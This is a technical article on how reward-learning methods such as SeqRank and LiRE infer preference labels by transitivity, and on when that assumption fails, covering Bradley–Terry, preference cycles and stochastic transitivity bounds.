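# Inferring preference labels by transitivity in reward learning, and where the assumption fails

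## Comparison labels, reward models and transitivity

Reward learning trains an AI system on human judgments of its behavior, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for doing well. Suppose a person watching short clips of a simulated robot learning to walk prefers clip A to clip B and clip B to clip C. The training software then stores a third judgment, A over C, which the person never gave. It assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Some training methods rely on this assumption explicitly, most directly SeqRank, the robot-learning method of Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The assumption gives the software extra training data without more human judgments, but when it fails, the system learns from a preference the person doesn't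 have.

The robot case follows the setup in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and typically took three to five seconds to answer. They could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. Each pick is a comparison label, a record that an annotator judged one of two items better than the other. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 such labels, which the researchers themselves provided in under an hour. In later work on chatbots, the two items are usually answers to the same prompt, and the annotator is sometimes an AI model.

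A comparison label records an annotator's judgment and does not establish which answer is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators work under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

People use rating scales differently, so on a scale from 1 to 5, one person's 4 may mean the same as another's 3. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A comparison such as "A is better" seems to give a learning system less information than a score, but it avoids this problem because the same person judges both items at the same time.

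There is decent evidence that comparing is also faster and less error-prone than scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments, each with 100 online workers, on tasks such as judging the areas of circles or the distances between cities. Some workers gave numbers and others only said which of two items was larger. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. Direct comparison was faster and had a lower error rate on all seven tasks, but the difference in error rate varied widely. On city distances, the error rate was 17% for comparing and 46% for scoring. On rating advertising taglines, where "error" could only mean disagreement between workers, it was 29% for comparing and 31% for scoring.

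In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with eight people judging how well captions fit images. Pairs of raters agreed 95% of the time when they compared two captioned images and 90% when they compared two captions for one image, against 85% when the researchers derived the comparisons from ratings. The 95% makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because many of those pairs were far apart in quality. Comparing also saved little time, taking about 9.5 seconds per question against 10.2 for rating.

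Shah and colleagues note that a comparison carries a single bit of information, while an answer on a scale of 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. Reward learning therefore needs many comparisons, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of clips. A set of 100 clips makes 4,950 pairs, which would take one person five and a half hours to label at four seconds each.

Human comparisons cost far more for text than for short clips. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels on clips at about five hours of work, or 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. For text, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about 500,000 dollars, according to Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.30 to 1.55 dollars per human comparison of chatbot answers, and one to two cents for a comparison that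 AI models both write and judge. Inferring the preference between A and C instead of asking for it therefore saves little money unless the judgment has to come from a person.

### From labels to rewards

A robot in training constantly produces new behavior, and people cannot judge every step. Researchers therefore train a second model to predict the labels and use its predictions in place of human judgments. This is usually a scalar reward model, which assigns each item a single number called its reward. The robot or chatbot is then trained to earn a high reward. In language models, the reward typically comes from a single numerical output on top of the network. For robot clips, the model of Christiano and colleagues assigns a reward to each moment and adds up the rewards over the clip. People still label robot behavior by comparing whole clips, and as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling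 for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, these comparisons constrain only the order of the clips and leave the reward of each step open.

The link between rewards and labels is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two items, and the logistic function σ turns their difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5. If the model assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to clips A, B and C, it predicts A over B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, B over C with the same probability, and A over C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

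Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed labels probable. The quantity that it minimizes is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is

loss = −log P(the choice that the annotator made)

If the annotator picked A over B, the loss on that label is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the annotator picked B, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the label moves the two rewards toward each other with a gradient more than twice as large as if the annotator had picked A. The total loss is the sum over all labels, so every label affects the rewards, whether a person gave it or the software inferred it.

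This formula depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all three changes no prediction. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that for language models this arbitrary shift can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. Standard chatbot labels compare answers to the same prompt, so transitivity can be used to infer new labels only where annotators have judged at least three answers to one prompt.

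Under the plain formula, the chance of picking the worse item shrinks toward zero as the gap in reward grows, but real annotators sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the chance of a wrong pick never falls below 5%.

### Transitivity and transitive closure

Preferences are transitive if, for every three items, whoever prefers the first to the second and the second to the third also prefers the first to the third. The typical failure is a cycle, a set of preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No scalar reward model can represent one:

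Labels that prefer A to B and B to C require rewards with r_A > r_B > r_C, so r_A > r_C. A label that prefers C to A requires r_C > r_A, which contradicts r_A > r_C.

So the transitivity assumption enters reward learning even when nobody infers labels. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, list transitivity among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and add that real preferences violate it. Inferring labels goes further than the model. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the model gives a 12% chance that the person would pick C over A, but the software stores the inferred label in the same form as one the person gave.

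Inference can also run through more than three items. Draw each clip as a point and each label as an arrow from the preferred clip to the other, and suppose an annotator has given three labels on four clips:

A → B, B → C, B → D

Paths of arrows lead from A to C and from A to D, so transitivity implies that A is preferred to both C and D. Adding these two comparisons to the three labels gives the transitive closure, which is the original set of comparisons plus every comparison that transitivity implies from it. The closure covers five of the six possible pairs of the four clips. No path connects C and D, so the software has to request a label for that pair or leave it out.

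If the annotator adds one more label, D over A, the labels form a cycle, A → B → D → A. The closure then contains both orders for three of the six pairs (A and B, B and D, and A and D) and places A above itself. Any method that builds on the closure needs a way to prevent or remove such contradictions.

### Where a recorded cycle comes from

A data set can come to contain the labels A over B, B over C and C over A in at least four ways, not all of which require anyone to have circular preferences. The software would have inferred A over C from the first two labels, and whether that inference is correct depends on how the three labels arose.

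The annotator may simply have made a mistake, for example by missing a stumble at the end of a clip. If the mistaken label is C over A, the inferred comparison is right and the given one is wrong. If it is A over B, the inferred comparison inherits the error. Such cycles need not be rare, even when the rewards have a strict order. If the three clips have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, an annotator who chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with each choice independent of the others, will record a cycle about 13% of the time.

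Preferences can also change between labels. Contractors in the robot experiments worked for up to five hours, and a shuffling gait may look better after a hundred falls. Suppose an annotator's ranking, from best to worst, is C, A, B at first and B, C, A later. The annotator labels A over B early on and B over C later, and both labels are correct when given. But the inferred label, A over C, was never true, because the annotator preferred C to A throughout.

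It is hard to tell from labels alone whether a person slipped or changed their mind. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people judge the same pairs of chatbot answers in two sessions, and they picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every mismatch was a reversal, a slip rate of 20% per label would produce this figure with no changes of mind (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and so would changes of mind on 32% of the pairs with no slips. Agreement was higher where the person had first called one answer much better (74%) than where they had called it only slightly better (59%), which is consistent with either explanation.

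A cyclic preference can also be stable, in which case the annotator makes no mistake and would give the same three answers tomorrow. This can happen when the annotator judges different pairs by different features, a cause that *REBEL* (2024), a paper on training language models, names explicitly. For example, an annotator might pick the faster robot if the difference in speed is easy to see, and otherwise the steadier one. Clip A shows the slowest and steadiest robot, clip C the fastest and shakiest, and clip B one in between. A and B look about equally fast, so the annotator prefers A for its steadiness, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C is visibly faster than A, so the annotator prefers C to A. Inferring from the first two labels that A beats C is therefore wrong every time, and more careful labeling will not help. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement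 Learning* (2024), which itself relies on transitivity, acknowledges that violations can occur even with noiseless labels and remain a challenge for scalar reward models in general. The possibility of such preferences does not show how common they are, which is an empirical question.

The last source of intransitivity is disagreement between annotators, since most data sets pool labels from many people. If one annotator compares A with B, another B with C, and a third C with A, their labels can form a cycle even though each annotator's own ranking is transitive. Majority votes do not remove the problem, because majority preferences can also form a cycle (Condorcet's paradox). Annotators often disagree. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its researchers independently labeled the same 50 pairs of answers under the same instructions and agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness but only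 60% for summaries. A comparison inferred by combining two people's labels may match neither person's preferences.

Different tests of transitivity detect different sources among these four. Asking the same person the same question again after a short time mostly measures slips, while longer gaps also pick up more changes of mind. To identify a settled cycle, an experimenter has to observe the same person repeating it more often than slips would explain. Agreement rates between annotators are useful for studying the effects of pooling, but they provide almost no evidence about whether any one person's preferences are cyclic. A simple count of cycles in a large data set combines all four sources. Repeated labels can correct a slip by majority vote, dates on the labels help with changing preferences, and a record of who gave each label lets the software keep its inferences within one person.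 None of these remedies helps with a settled cycle, which leaves a choice between accepting the error and no longer giving each item a single number.

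## How comparisons are inferred and what they add

Software can infer a comparison only from labels that share an item. If an annotator judges 100 pairs made up of 200 different clips, no further comparisons can be inferred. Researchers who want inferred comparisons therefore have to choose pairs that share clips, and their choice of pairs determines how many comparisons they get from each label. Hwang and colleagues define feedback efficiency as the number of training comparisons, given and inferred, divided by the number of labels that a person gave. It equals 1 when no pairs share a clip.

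### Rankings turned into pairs

The simplest way to link labels is to ask for a whole ranking. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where annotators ranked between 4 and 9 answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers implies K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36. Someone ranking nine answers is unlikely to compare all 36 pairs directly, so transitivity supplies many of them. A ranking also cannot record a cycle, so an annotator with cyclic preferences has to give up one of them.

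At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, as if each were a separate observation. A single pass over this data made the InstructGPT reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training pairs well and new pairs badly. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer occurs in eight pairs, so after shuffling, the model adjusts itself to the same text at eight different points in one pass. The model tended to overfit after a single pass anyway, and this repetition amounted to several passes over the same answers.

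The fix was to process all pairs from one prompt in the same training step and average their losses:

loss for one prompt = −(1 / (K(K−1)/2)) × Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

The sum runs over all pairs in the ranking, with w the higher-ranked answer and l the lower-ranked one. Each prompt now causes one update. As Lambert explains, the averaging also stops prompts with many answers from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would contribute six times as many loss terms as a prompt with four. Grouping also saves computation, because the model scores each of the nine answers once, whereas processing the 36 pairs separately would require 72 scores.

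Later projects ran into the same problem. *Cheems* (2025), which describes the training of Chinese reward models, fills its batches so that no answer appears in more than one batch, even though this skips some available comparisons. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, converted scientists' ratings of research hypotheses into pairs. When they included the pairs that transitivity implies, accuracy rose to nearly 90% on the training data but stayed below 60% on the test data, so they went back to using only pairs of neighbors in each scientist's ranking.

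### Comparing one new clip at a time

Ranking nine texts is hard work, and ranking nine video clips from memory is harder. In SeqRank, Hwang and colleagues keep the easy question of which of two clips is better and link the questions instead. The annotator first compares two randomly chosen clips. Every later question introduces one new clip, the challenger, and pits it against a clip that the annotator has already seen, the defender. The method comes in two versions:

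- In sequential comparison, the defender is always the most recent clip.
- In root comparison, the defender is the best clip so far.

After N labels on N + 1 clips, the software adds every comparison that transitivity implies.

The paper illustrates this with ten clips whose true rewards, in order of appearance, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. It is convenient to name each clip by its reward. An annotator who always picks the clip with the higher reward gives these nine labels under sequential comparison:

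5 over 2, 5 over 1, 8 over 1, 8 over 6, 6 over 4, 4 over 3, 7 over 3, 9 over 7, 10 over 9

Transitivity yields new comparisons only where the rewards keep falling or rising for at least three clips in a row. This happens twice, in the falling run 8, 6, 4, 3 and the rising run 3, 7, 9, 10. In each run, the four clips form six pairs. The annotator has labeled three of these and the software infers the other three, so the two runs raise the total from 9 pairs to 15.

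Root comparison turns the same ten clips into 26 pairs:

| New clip | Best clip so far | Outcome | Pairs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | new clip wins | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | new clip loses | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | new clip wins | 3 |
| 6, 4, 3, 7 | 8 | each loses | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | new clip wins | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | new clip wins | 9 |

If a challenger beats the best clip so far, transitivity implies that it also beats every earlier clip. A losing challenger adds only the label from its own comparison, because its position among the other losers remains unknown.

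This order of clips happens to favor the root method, because the two best clips come last and account for 15 of the 17 inferred comparisons. In reverse order, clip 10 would win all nine comparisons and the software could infer nothing with the root method, while sequential comparison would still give 15 pairs. With either method, N labels give at least N pairs and at most N(N+1)/2.

The average over random orders is easy to work out for root comparison. The nth clip is the best so far with probability 1/n, in which case it adds n − 1 pairs. Otherwise it adds one. The expected gain is therefore (1/n)(n − 1) + (1 − 1/n) = 2(1 − 1/n), and adding this up over M clips gives

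expected pairs = 2 × (M − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M))

For ten clips this is 14.1, far below the 26 in the example. Feedback efficiency approaches 2 as the number of clips grows and is 1.92 after 100 labels.

For sequential comparison, Hwang and colleagues derive a limit of 1/(e − 2) ≈ 1.392 pairs per label, and their formula gives 12.1 pairs for ten clips. These figures are slightly too low. A stretch of k clips is entirely rising or entirely falling with probability 2/k!, and each such stretch links the two clips at its ends. Counting this way gives 12.4 pairs for ten clips and a limit of 2(e − 2) ≈ 1.437. The case of four clips can be checked by hand. The 24 possible orders produce 90 pairs in total, an average of 3.75, but the published recurrence gives 3.72. The recurrence treats the clips after each run as freshly shuffled, although the clip that follows a rising run must be lower than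 the run's last clip. Root comparison still yields more pairs on average, but its advantage for ten clips is about 14%, much less than the example suggests.

### Sorted lists and knockout tournaments

SeqRank leaves many clips unordered. LiRE, which Choi and colleagues present in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collects several labels for each new clip and uses binary search to find its exact place in a ranked list. Suppose the list holds the first seven clips of the SeqRank example, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, and the new clip is 7. The annotator compares it with the middle clip, 4, and prefers the new one. That leaves 5, 6 and 8, so the next comparison is with 6, and the last is with 8. These three labels determine the clip's place in the list, and therefore how it compares with all seven others.

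For short lists, this is no better than root comparison. Ranking ten clips takes about 22 labels on average and gives all 45 pairs, or about two per label. Nine labels would typically rank only five clips, giving ten pairs. The advantage comes with longer lists, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length, while the number of labels needed to place one more clip grows only with its logarithm. By default, LiRE uses 100 labels on a list before starting a new one. Without ties, 100 labels would rank about 28 clips on average, giving 378 pairs, or 3.8 per label.

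LiRE's measured feedback efficiency is much higher, at 11.3, because annotators can declare ties. When an annotator judges a new clip equal to one already in the list, the new clip joins that clip's group, the search ends, and the software infers its comparisons with all other clips from the group's place in the ranking. In these experiments, a simulated annotator declared a tie whenever the difference in reward fell below a threshold. The average list had only 9.3 groups, and 100 labels were enough to place about 47 clips. Most of the gain therefore depends on assuming that ties are transitive too, which fails when several differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one.

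LiRE's training data include pairs from the same group, labeled as equal. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) presents a way to train language models directly on a graph of preferences, with a more cautious treatment of ties. The method also groups answers of the same level, but it draws arrows only between groups, so the model is never trained to give tied answers the same score.

Using more labels per clip means the annotator sees less of the robot's behavior. For 100 labels, independent pairs cover 200 clips, SeqRank covers 101 and LiRE about 47. LiRE also needs each answer before it can choose the next question, so several annotators cannot work on one list at the same time.

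A knockout tournament avoids part of this delay, because all matches in a round can run in parallel. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian language model, describes tournaments between answers from different models, with another language model as the judge. With eight answers, the first round has four matches and gives four pairs. Each of the two semifinal winners beats its opponent and, by transitivity, the answer its opponent eliminated, which adds four pairs. The winner of the final beats the other finalist and the three answers ranked below that finalist, which adds another four. Seven matches therefore give twelve pairs. In general, n − 1 matches give (n/2) × log₂ n pairs when n is a power of two, whichever answers win. For 64 answers, that is about three pairs per match, while root comparison would average less than two.

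### Trees of text

The tree in *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is made of text, not comparison results. A language model writes an answer to a prompt, and the software cuts the answer into segments. The model then writes a different continuation from one of the cuts. Repeating this produces a tree in which every path from the prompt to a tip is a full answer and neighboring answers share their opening. The researchers drew random pairs of answers from the tree, about 20,000 for each of three tasks, and had GPT-4 label every pair rather than inferring any labels by transitivity.

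The comparison group used the same number of pairs, but the model had written the answers independently. Language models trained on the tree data won 65% of direct comparisons on average, ranging from 58% for dialogue summaries to 74% for conversation, with GPT-4 again as the judge. So the way a data set links its items can improve a reward model even when no comparisons are inferred. Annotators who skip the shared opening also have about a fifth less text to read.

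Qiu and colleagues explain this with a theory that treats all possible answers as points in a network. Labels connect some of the points, and so do similarities that the language model learned in its earlier training. To judge two answers that nobody has compared, the reward model has to rely on a path of these connections, and its uncertainty depends on the paths available. In their account, a trained reward model does the equivalent of multi-step inference. If they are right, it already makes the transitive inferences that SeqRank and LiRE add to the training data as labels.

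### What an inferred comparison adds

The software computes an inferred comparison from labels that it already holds, so the comparison contains no new information about the annotator. It doesn't change the ranking that fits the data either, because a scalar reward model that fits A over B and B over C already ranks A over C. What changes is how strongly training pushes on each reward. With the inferred comparison, the loss for the three clips is

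loss = −ln σ(r_A − r_B) − ln σ(r_B − r_C) − ln σ(r_A − r_C)

The slope of this loss gives the upward push on A:

push on A = σ(r_B − r_A) + σ(r_C − r_A)

The first term comes from the label A over B and the second from the inferred comparison. If the three rewards are evenly spaced, C gets an equal push downward, and the pushes on B cancel out. The size of the extra push depends on the gap between neighbors:

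| Gap between neighbors | Push on A from the given label | Push on A from the inferred comparison | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.0025 | 5% |

At the start of training, when all rewards are equal, the inferred comparison doubles the gradient on the rewards of A and C. Counting each of the two given labels twice would have the same effect. Once the model gives the clips clearly different rewards, the inferred comparison adds very little, because the model already assigns a probability close to 1 to A being preferred over C.

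The two clips in an inferred comparison usually differ widely in reward, because at least one other clip ranks between them. In the root version of the ten-clip example, the average difference in true reward is 2.7 for the nine given labels and 5.4 for the 17 inferred comparisons. The inferred comparisons are therefore mostly easy pairs that the model would soon rank correctly anyway.

In longer chains, the inferred pairs speed up learning. Take five clips in a known order, all starting with the same reward. If training uses only the four neighboring pairs, the second-best clip is pushed up by 0.5 for beating the third and down by 0.5 for losing to the first, which cancels out. The same happens to the third and fourth clips, so at first only the two ends of the ranking move. With all ten pairs, the pushes from best to worst are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, so the whole ranking begins to spread out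 in the first step. This matters when training is short, and reward models for chatbots are often trained for only one pass over their data.

Choi and colleagues go further and argue that a model trained on all three pairs from a ranked list A, B, C can learn that the preference for A over C is stronger than the preference for A over B, which it cannot learn from independently chosen pairs. They are right about independent pairs, but the benefit comes from labels that share clips, not from the inferred comparison. Any scalar model that fits the two neighboring labels has r_A − r_C = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C), which is larger than either part. Shared clips also bring items closer together. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) found shorter paths between recorded runs in a data set built around a ranked chain than in one made of random pairs.

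This complicates the evidence for SeqRank and LiRE, both of which trained better robots than independent pairs did in the original experiments. Those comparisons both change the choice of questions and add inferred pairs. A cleaner test keeps the labels fixed and removes only the inferred pairs. *T-pro 2.0* reports such a test for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 0.533 on a Russian translation of the benchmark RewardBench 2 without the inferred pairs and 0.587 with them. The improvement came from data that contain no new judgments, though some of it may reflect more training steps on the same answers. Bao and colleagues saw the opposite, so the extra weight can evidently help or hurt.

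### More pairs against dependent pairs

Standard guarantees in learning theory assume that training examples are independent, and inferred comparisons are not. In the root version of the ten-clip example, the single label "9 over 8" supports 16 of the 26 pairs because it links clips 9 and 10 to clip 8 and the seven clips below it. If that label is wrong, all 16 pairs lose their support.

Hwang and colleagues try to quantify this trade-off. They draw each training pair as a point and connect any two pairs that are not independent. Let Δ be the largest number of connections at any point and S the total number of pairs. Their main bound then has the form

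expected loss on new pairs ≤ average loss on training pairs + c × √((Δ + 1) / S)

The factor c depends on the number of clips per round and on how certain the bound should be. More pairs increase S, which tightens the bound, but also increase Δ, which loosens it. After T rounds of labeling with a fixed number of clips per round, the second term shrinks as √(ln T / T) for independent pairs and root comparison, and slightly more slowly, as √((ln T)² / T), for sequential comparison. According to the paper, root comparison therefore adds pairs without slowing the rate and has a better guarantee than sequential comparison.

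These rates hide the size of Δ. With 100 labels per round and 1,000 rounds, the paper's formulas give roughly the following:

| Method | Pairs per round | Upper limit on Δ | √((Δ + 1) / S), relative to independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequential comparison | 139 | 14 | 3 |
| Root comparison | 192 | 199 | 10 |

In root comparison, Δ grows as fast as the number of pairs per round, so the extra pairs don't tighten the bound. Both versions of SeqRank have the same factor c, so the guarantee for sequential comparison is about three times tighter here. Root comparison would have the tighter guarantee only after more than 10⁵⁰ rounds. Independent pairs have the smallest value in the table, but they involve 200 clips per round instead of 101, and c grows with the number of clips, so their value can't be compared directly with SeqRank's.

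In practice the order was reversed, and robots trained with root comparison did best. The bound is evidently too loose to predict which method works better, and the researchers expect a tighter one exists.

The second result is that the loss on the training pairs falls faster with SeqRank than with independent pairs. The argument assumes that the number of training steps is proportional to the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs doubles the steps and halves the remaining error. But going through the given labels twice would also double the steps. The result is therefore about computation, whereas the scarce resource in reward learning is labels.

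### Why these methods never record a cycle

Every question in a SeqRank round introduces a clip that has no labels yet, so a single label attaches it to the others. N labels therefore connect N + 1 clips in a tree, with exactly one path between any two clips. These labels can't form a cycle, because a cycle needs at least as many labels as clips (three labels for three clips, for instance).

As a result, an annotator's answers can't contradict each other. Nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers, and each set is consistent with some ranking of the ten clips. Labels chosen by coin toss are therefore as consistent as a careful annotator's. If someone has a settled preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, SeqRank may collect the first two labels and infer A over C without collecting the direct comparison of A and C that would reveal the mistake. So the absence of cycles in such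 data is no evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

Knockout tournaments can't record a cycle either, since n − 1 matches between n answers also form a tree. LiRE collects more labels than there are clips, so its labels don't form a tree, but they still can't contain a cycle. Once the annotator has preferred the new clip to clip 4, binary search never compares it with the lower-ranked clips 1, 2 and 3. Any procedure that skips every comparison whose result transitivity already implies will produce consistent data, whatever the annotator's preferences are.

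*BlitzRank* (2026), a method for ranking candidates with few queries, shows that a procedure can use transitivity and still detect cycles. Each query returns the preferences among all the candidates in a small set, which can include a cycle. BlitzRank places the candidates that form a cycle in a shared tier and ranks the others around them. In one example with six candidates, b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, so these three share a tier, with a ranked above them and e and f below.

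SeqRank could get similar protection if the annotator occasionally labeled a pair whose preference had already been inferred. The root version of the ten-clip example has 17 such pairs. Each check would use a label that could have introduced a new clip, and a check that confirmed the inference would add no new pair to the training data.

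## How often an inferred comparison should be right

An inferred comparison of A over C is right if the annotator would have given the same answer when asked. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the inference is right with some probability, P(A over C), which is the chance that a fresh label on this pair favors A. If one person gives all the labels, this chance reflects that person's own inconsistency, and if many people do, it also depends on who is asked.

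The probability that A is preferred to C depends on how often the two premises, A over B and B over C, hold and on why annotators are inconsistent. If each premise holds 90% of the time, the inferred comparison could be 99% reliable under one common assumption and only 80% reliable under another.

### Transitivity for probabilities

There are three standard ways to extend transitivity to probabilities. All three apply when both premises have a probability of at least one half:

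- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that P(A over C) is also at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires that it is at least as large as the smaller of the two premise probabilities.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that it is at least as large as the larger one.

Strong stochastic transitivity implies moderate, and moderate implies weak, as *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes. The economist Shuhua Si uses a slightly stricter moderate condition in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), under which P(A over C) must exceed the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C) unless all three probabilities are equal.

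Strong stochastic transitivity holds if every item has a place on a single scale and the choice between two items depends only on their places. A is then at least as far from C as from B, so the choice between A and C must be at least as clear. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the odds multiply:

odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C)

A premise with probability 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. Two such premises give odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.988.

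The weaker conditions allow for pairs that are hard to compare. In Si's example, choosing between laptops is easy when they differ only in color and much harder when they differ in brand, speed and storage. An annotator might choose A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 60% of the time, because A and C differ in many ways. These numbers satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the other two conditions.

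Strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley–Terry needs, often fails in practice. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls it very demanding and notes that numerous experiments contradict it. In one of them, a snack experiment that Si reanalyzes, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires that they choose KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 88%, but they did so only 61% of the time. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, also violated the stronger transitivity conditions as a whole, although GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time.

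Under the strong condition, the error in estimating all the choice probabilities among n items can shrink roughly as 1/n. But *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* proves that the moderate and weak conditions are too loose to permit meaningful estimates.

### Mixtures of rankings

The snack data can be explained simply, without hard comparisons, if some people like chocolate, others like fruit, and most people in both groups prefer KitKat to M&M's. Si shows that four groups, each with a fixed ranking and no randomness, reproduce the three percentages exactly.

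In the mixture model, every choice follows some transitive ranking, but the ranking can differ between people or moments. P(A over B) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with one person. Three times a week, a student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places from an alumni center (A), a business library (B) and a coffee shop (C). She always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. From her Monday classroom the order of closeness is ABC, on Wednesdays it is BCA, and on Fridays it is CAB. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The student concludes that her preferences are circular, although they are transitive on any given day.

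A mixture still puts a limit on the choice probabilities. Anyone who ranks C above A must reject at least one premise, by ranking B above A or C above B. The share of rankings with C above A therefore can't exceed the shares that reject each premise added together:

P(C over A) ≤ [1 − P(A over B)] + [1 − P(B over C)]

Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

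If each person ranks the items transitively, and 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then at least 80% prefer A to C. The share is exactly 80% if, for example, 80% of people rank the items ABC, 10% BCA and 10% CAB. The BCA group disagrees only with the first premise, the CAB group disagrees only with the second, and both groups prefer C to A.

For three items, moderate stochastic transitivity implies the triangle inequality, because the smaller of two probabilities is never below their sum minus one. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) points out that weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model don't imply each other. The adviser's choices come from a mixture but violate weak stochastic transitivity. The annotator with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture can produce these numbers,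 because the third would have to be at least 0.8. With up to five items, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities can come from a mixture. Larger sets need further conditions, and Si constructs a case with seven items that satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity but can't come from any mixture.

### What each assumption guarantees

The table gives the lowest P(A over C) that each assumption allows. For Bradley–Terry it is the exact value.

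| Assumption | Both premises 0.9 | Both 0.75 | Both 2/3 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 0.9 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.9 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | 0.9 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture of rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |

If both premises are above 0.5, the inferred comparison is always more reliable than either premise under Bradley–Terry, but it can be less reliable than both under a mixture. Once the premises fall below 0.75, a mixture no longer guarantees that most people would agree with the inference.

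The gap widens with longer chains. Each additional step multiplies the odds under Bradley–Terry, while under a mixture it can take away as much as the share of people who reject that step. A chain of k steps, each with probability p, has the floor

P(first over last) ≥ 1 − k(1 − p)

If each step in a five-step chain has probability 0.9, a mixture of rankings guarantees only a probability of at least 0.5 for the inferred comparison. With ten steps, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. Bradley–Terry gives a probability above 0.9999 for the same five steps. Strong and moderate stochastic transitivity both guarantee at least 0.9 for a chain of any length.

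SeqRank's root comparison relies heavily on such chains. In the ten-clip example, eight of the 17 inferred comparisons rest on two labels, seven on three and two on four. If each label has a probability of 0.9, these comparisons have probabilities of at least 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively under a mixture. The two that rest on four labels, including clip 10 over clip 2, have the highest probability under Bradley–Terry (0.9998) but the lowest guaranteed probability under a mixture.

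These floors are worst cases. The figure would fall to 0.5 after five steps only if half of the annotators ranked the six items in the expected order and the other half split evenly among the five rotations of that order, such as BCDEFA. Real annotators are unlikely to disagree in such a regular pattern. In the snack data, the floor for KitKat over fruit snacks was 0.42 and the actual figure was 0.61, about halfway between the floor and the Bradley–Terry prediction of 0.88.

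### Errors and cycles from noise alone

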